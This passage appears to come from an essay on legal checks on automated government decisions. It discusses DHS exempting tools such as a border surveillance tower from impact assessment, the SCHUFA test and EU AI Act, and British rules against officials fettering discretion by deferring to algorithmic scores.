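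The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has decided that several of its tools are not high-impact, although the policy presumes that they are. It reasons that staff do not rely fully on the output. One of the tools is a border surveillance tower that detects people, vehicles and animals. DHS argues that the tower "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

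Froude, who works for the legal group Democracy Forward but was writing in a personal capacity, goes too far in suggesting that nobody can judge independently after seeing an AI's output. Officials in several of the field studies did. DHS also has a point about the tower. It determines where agents look, but when they arrive they can see for themselves whether it detected a person or a cow.

But DHS's reasoning would excuse almost any system. A test of full reliance on an output is much harder to meet than a test of whether the output is a principal basis for the decision. A fraud score can be the main reason for stopping someone's benefit even if a caseworker also glances at the file. The exemption is also circular, because DHS avoids the assessment by saying that a person checks the output, and the assessment is one of the few things that might reveal whether the person does. DHS argued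 similarly about citizenship checks when it said that SAVE only supplied information to the states.

The CJEU's approach in the SCHUFA case would be a better test. Applying it would mean examining how often agents act against the tool's output and what they would do without it. The AI Act has a weaker protection against the same problem. A company can decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules because it poses no significant risk, but it must enter the system in a public database and document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see.

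### British officials must use their own judgment

Older rules in British administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers, apply to officials who only sign what a computer produces. When Parliament gives a minister the power to decide something, the minister or the department's staff must make the decision themselves, unless the law allows them to delegate it. They also may not "fetter" their discretion by following a fixed policy without considering the case in front of them.

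Zerilli and colleagues think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules. A caseworker who stops every benefit that the algorithm scores at 9 is fettering their discretion. If an outside company designed the score, the department may also have improperly delegated its power to that company. The rules apply to a simple spreadsheet as much as to AI, whether or not the system is classed as high-risk.

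The rule has rarely been tested against software. Zerilli and colleagues found that automation bias had not been a major legal concern in any of the six other countries they looked at. A court that finds a breach will also normally send the case back for a new decision, and the official may then consider it properly and still stop the benefit.

Proof is again the main obstacle. An official who spent ten seconds on a file and one who spent an hour may sign the same letter, and courts generally presume that officials have acted properly. Like the subpostmasters, a claimant would have to rebut a presumption with evidence that the other side holds, such as the department's records of how long the file was open and how often that official departs from the score.
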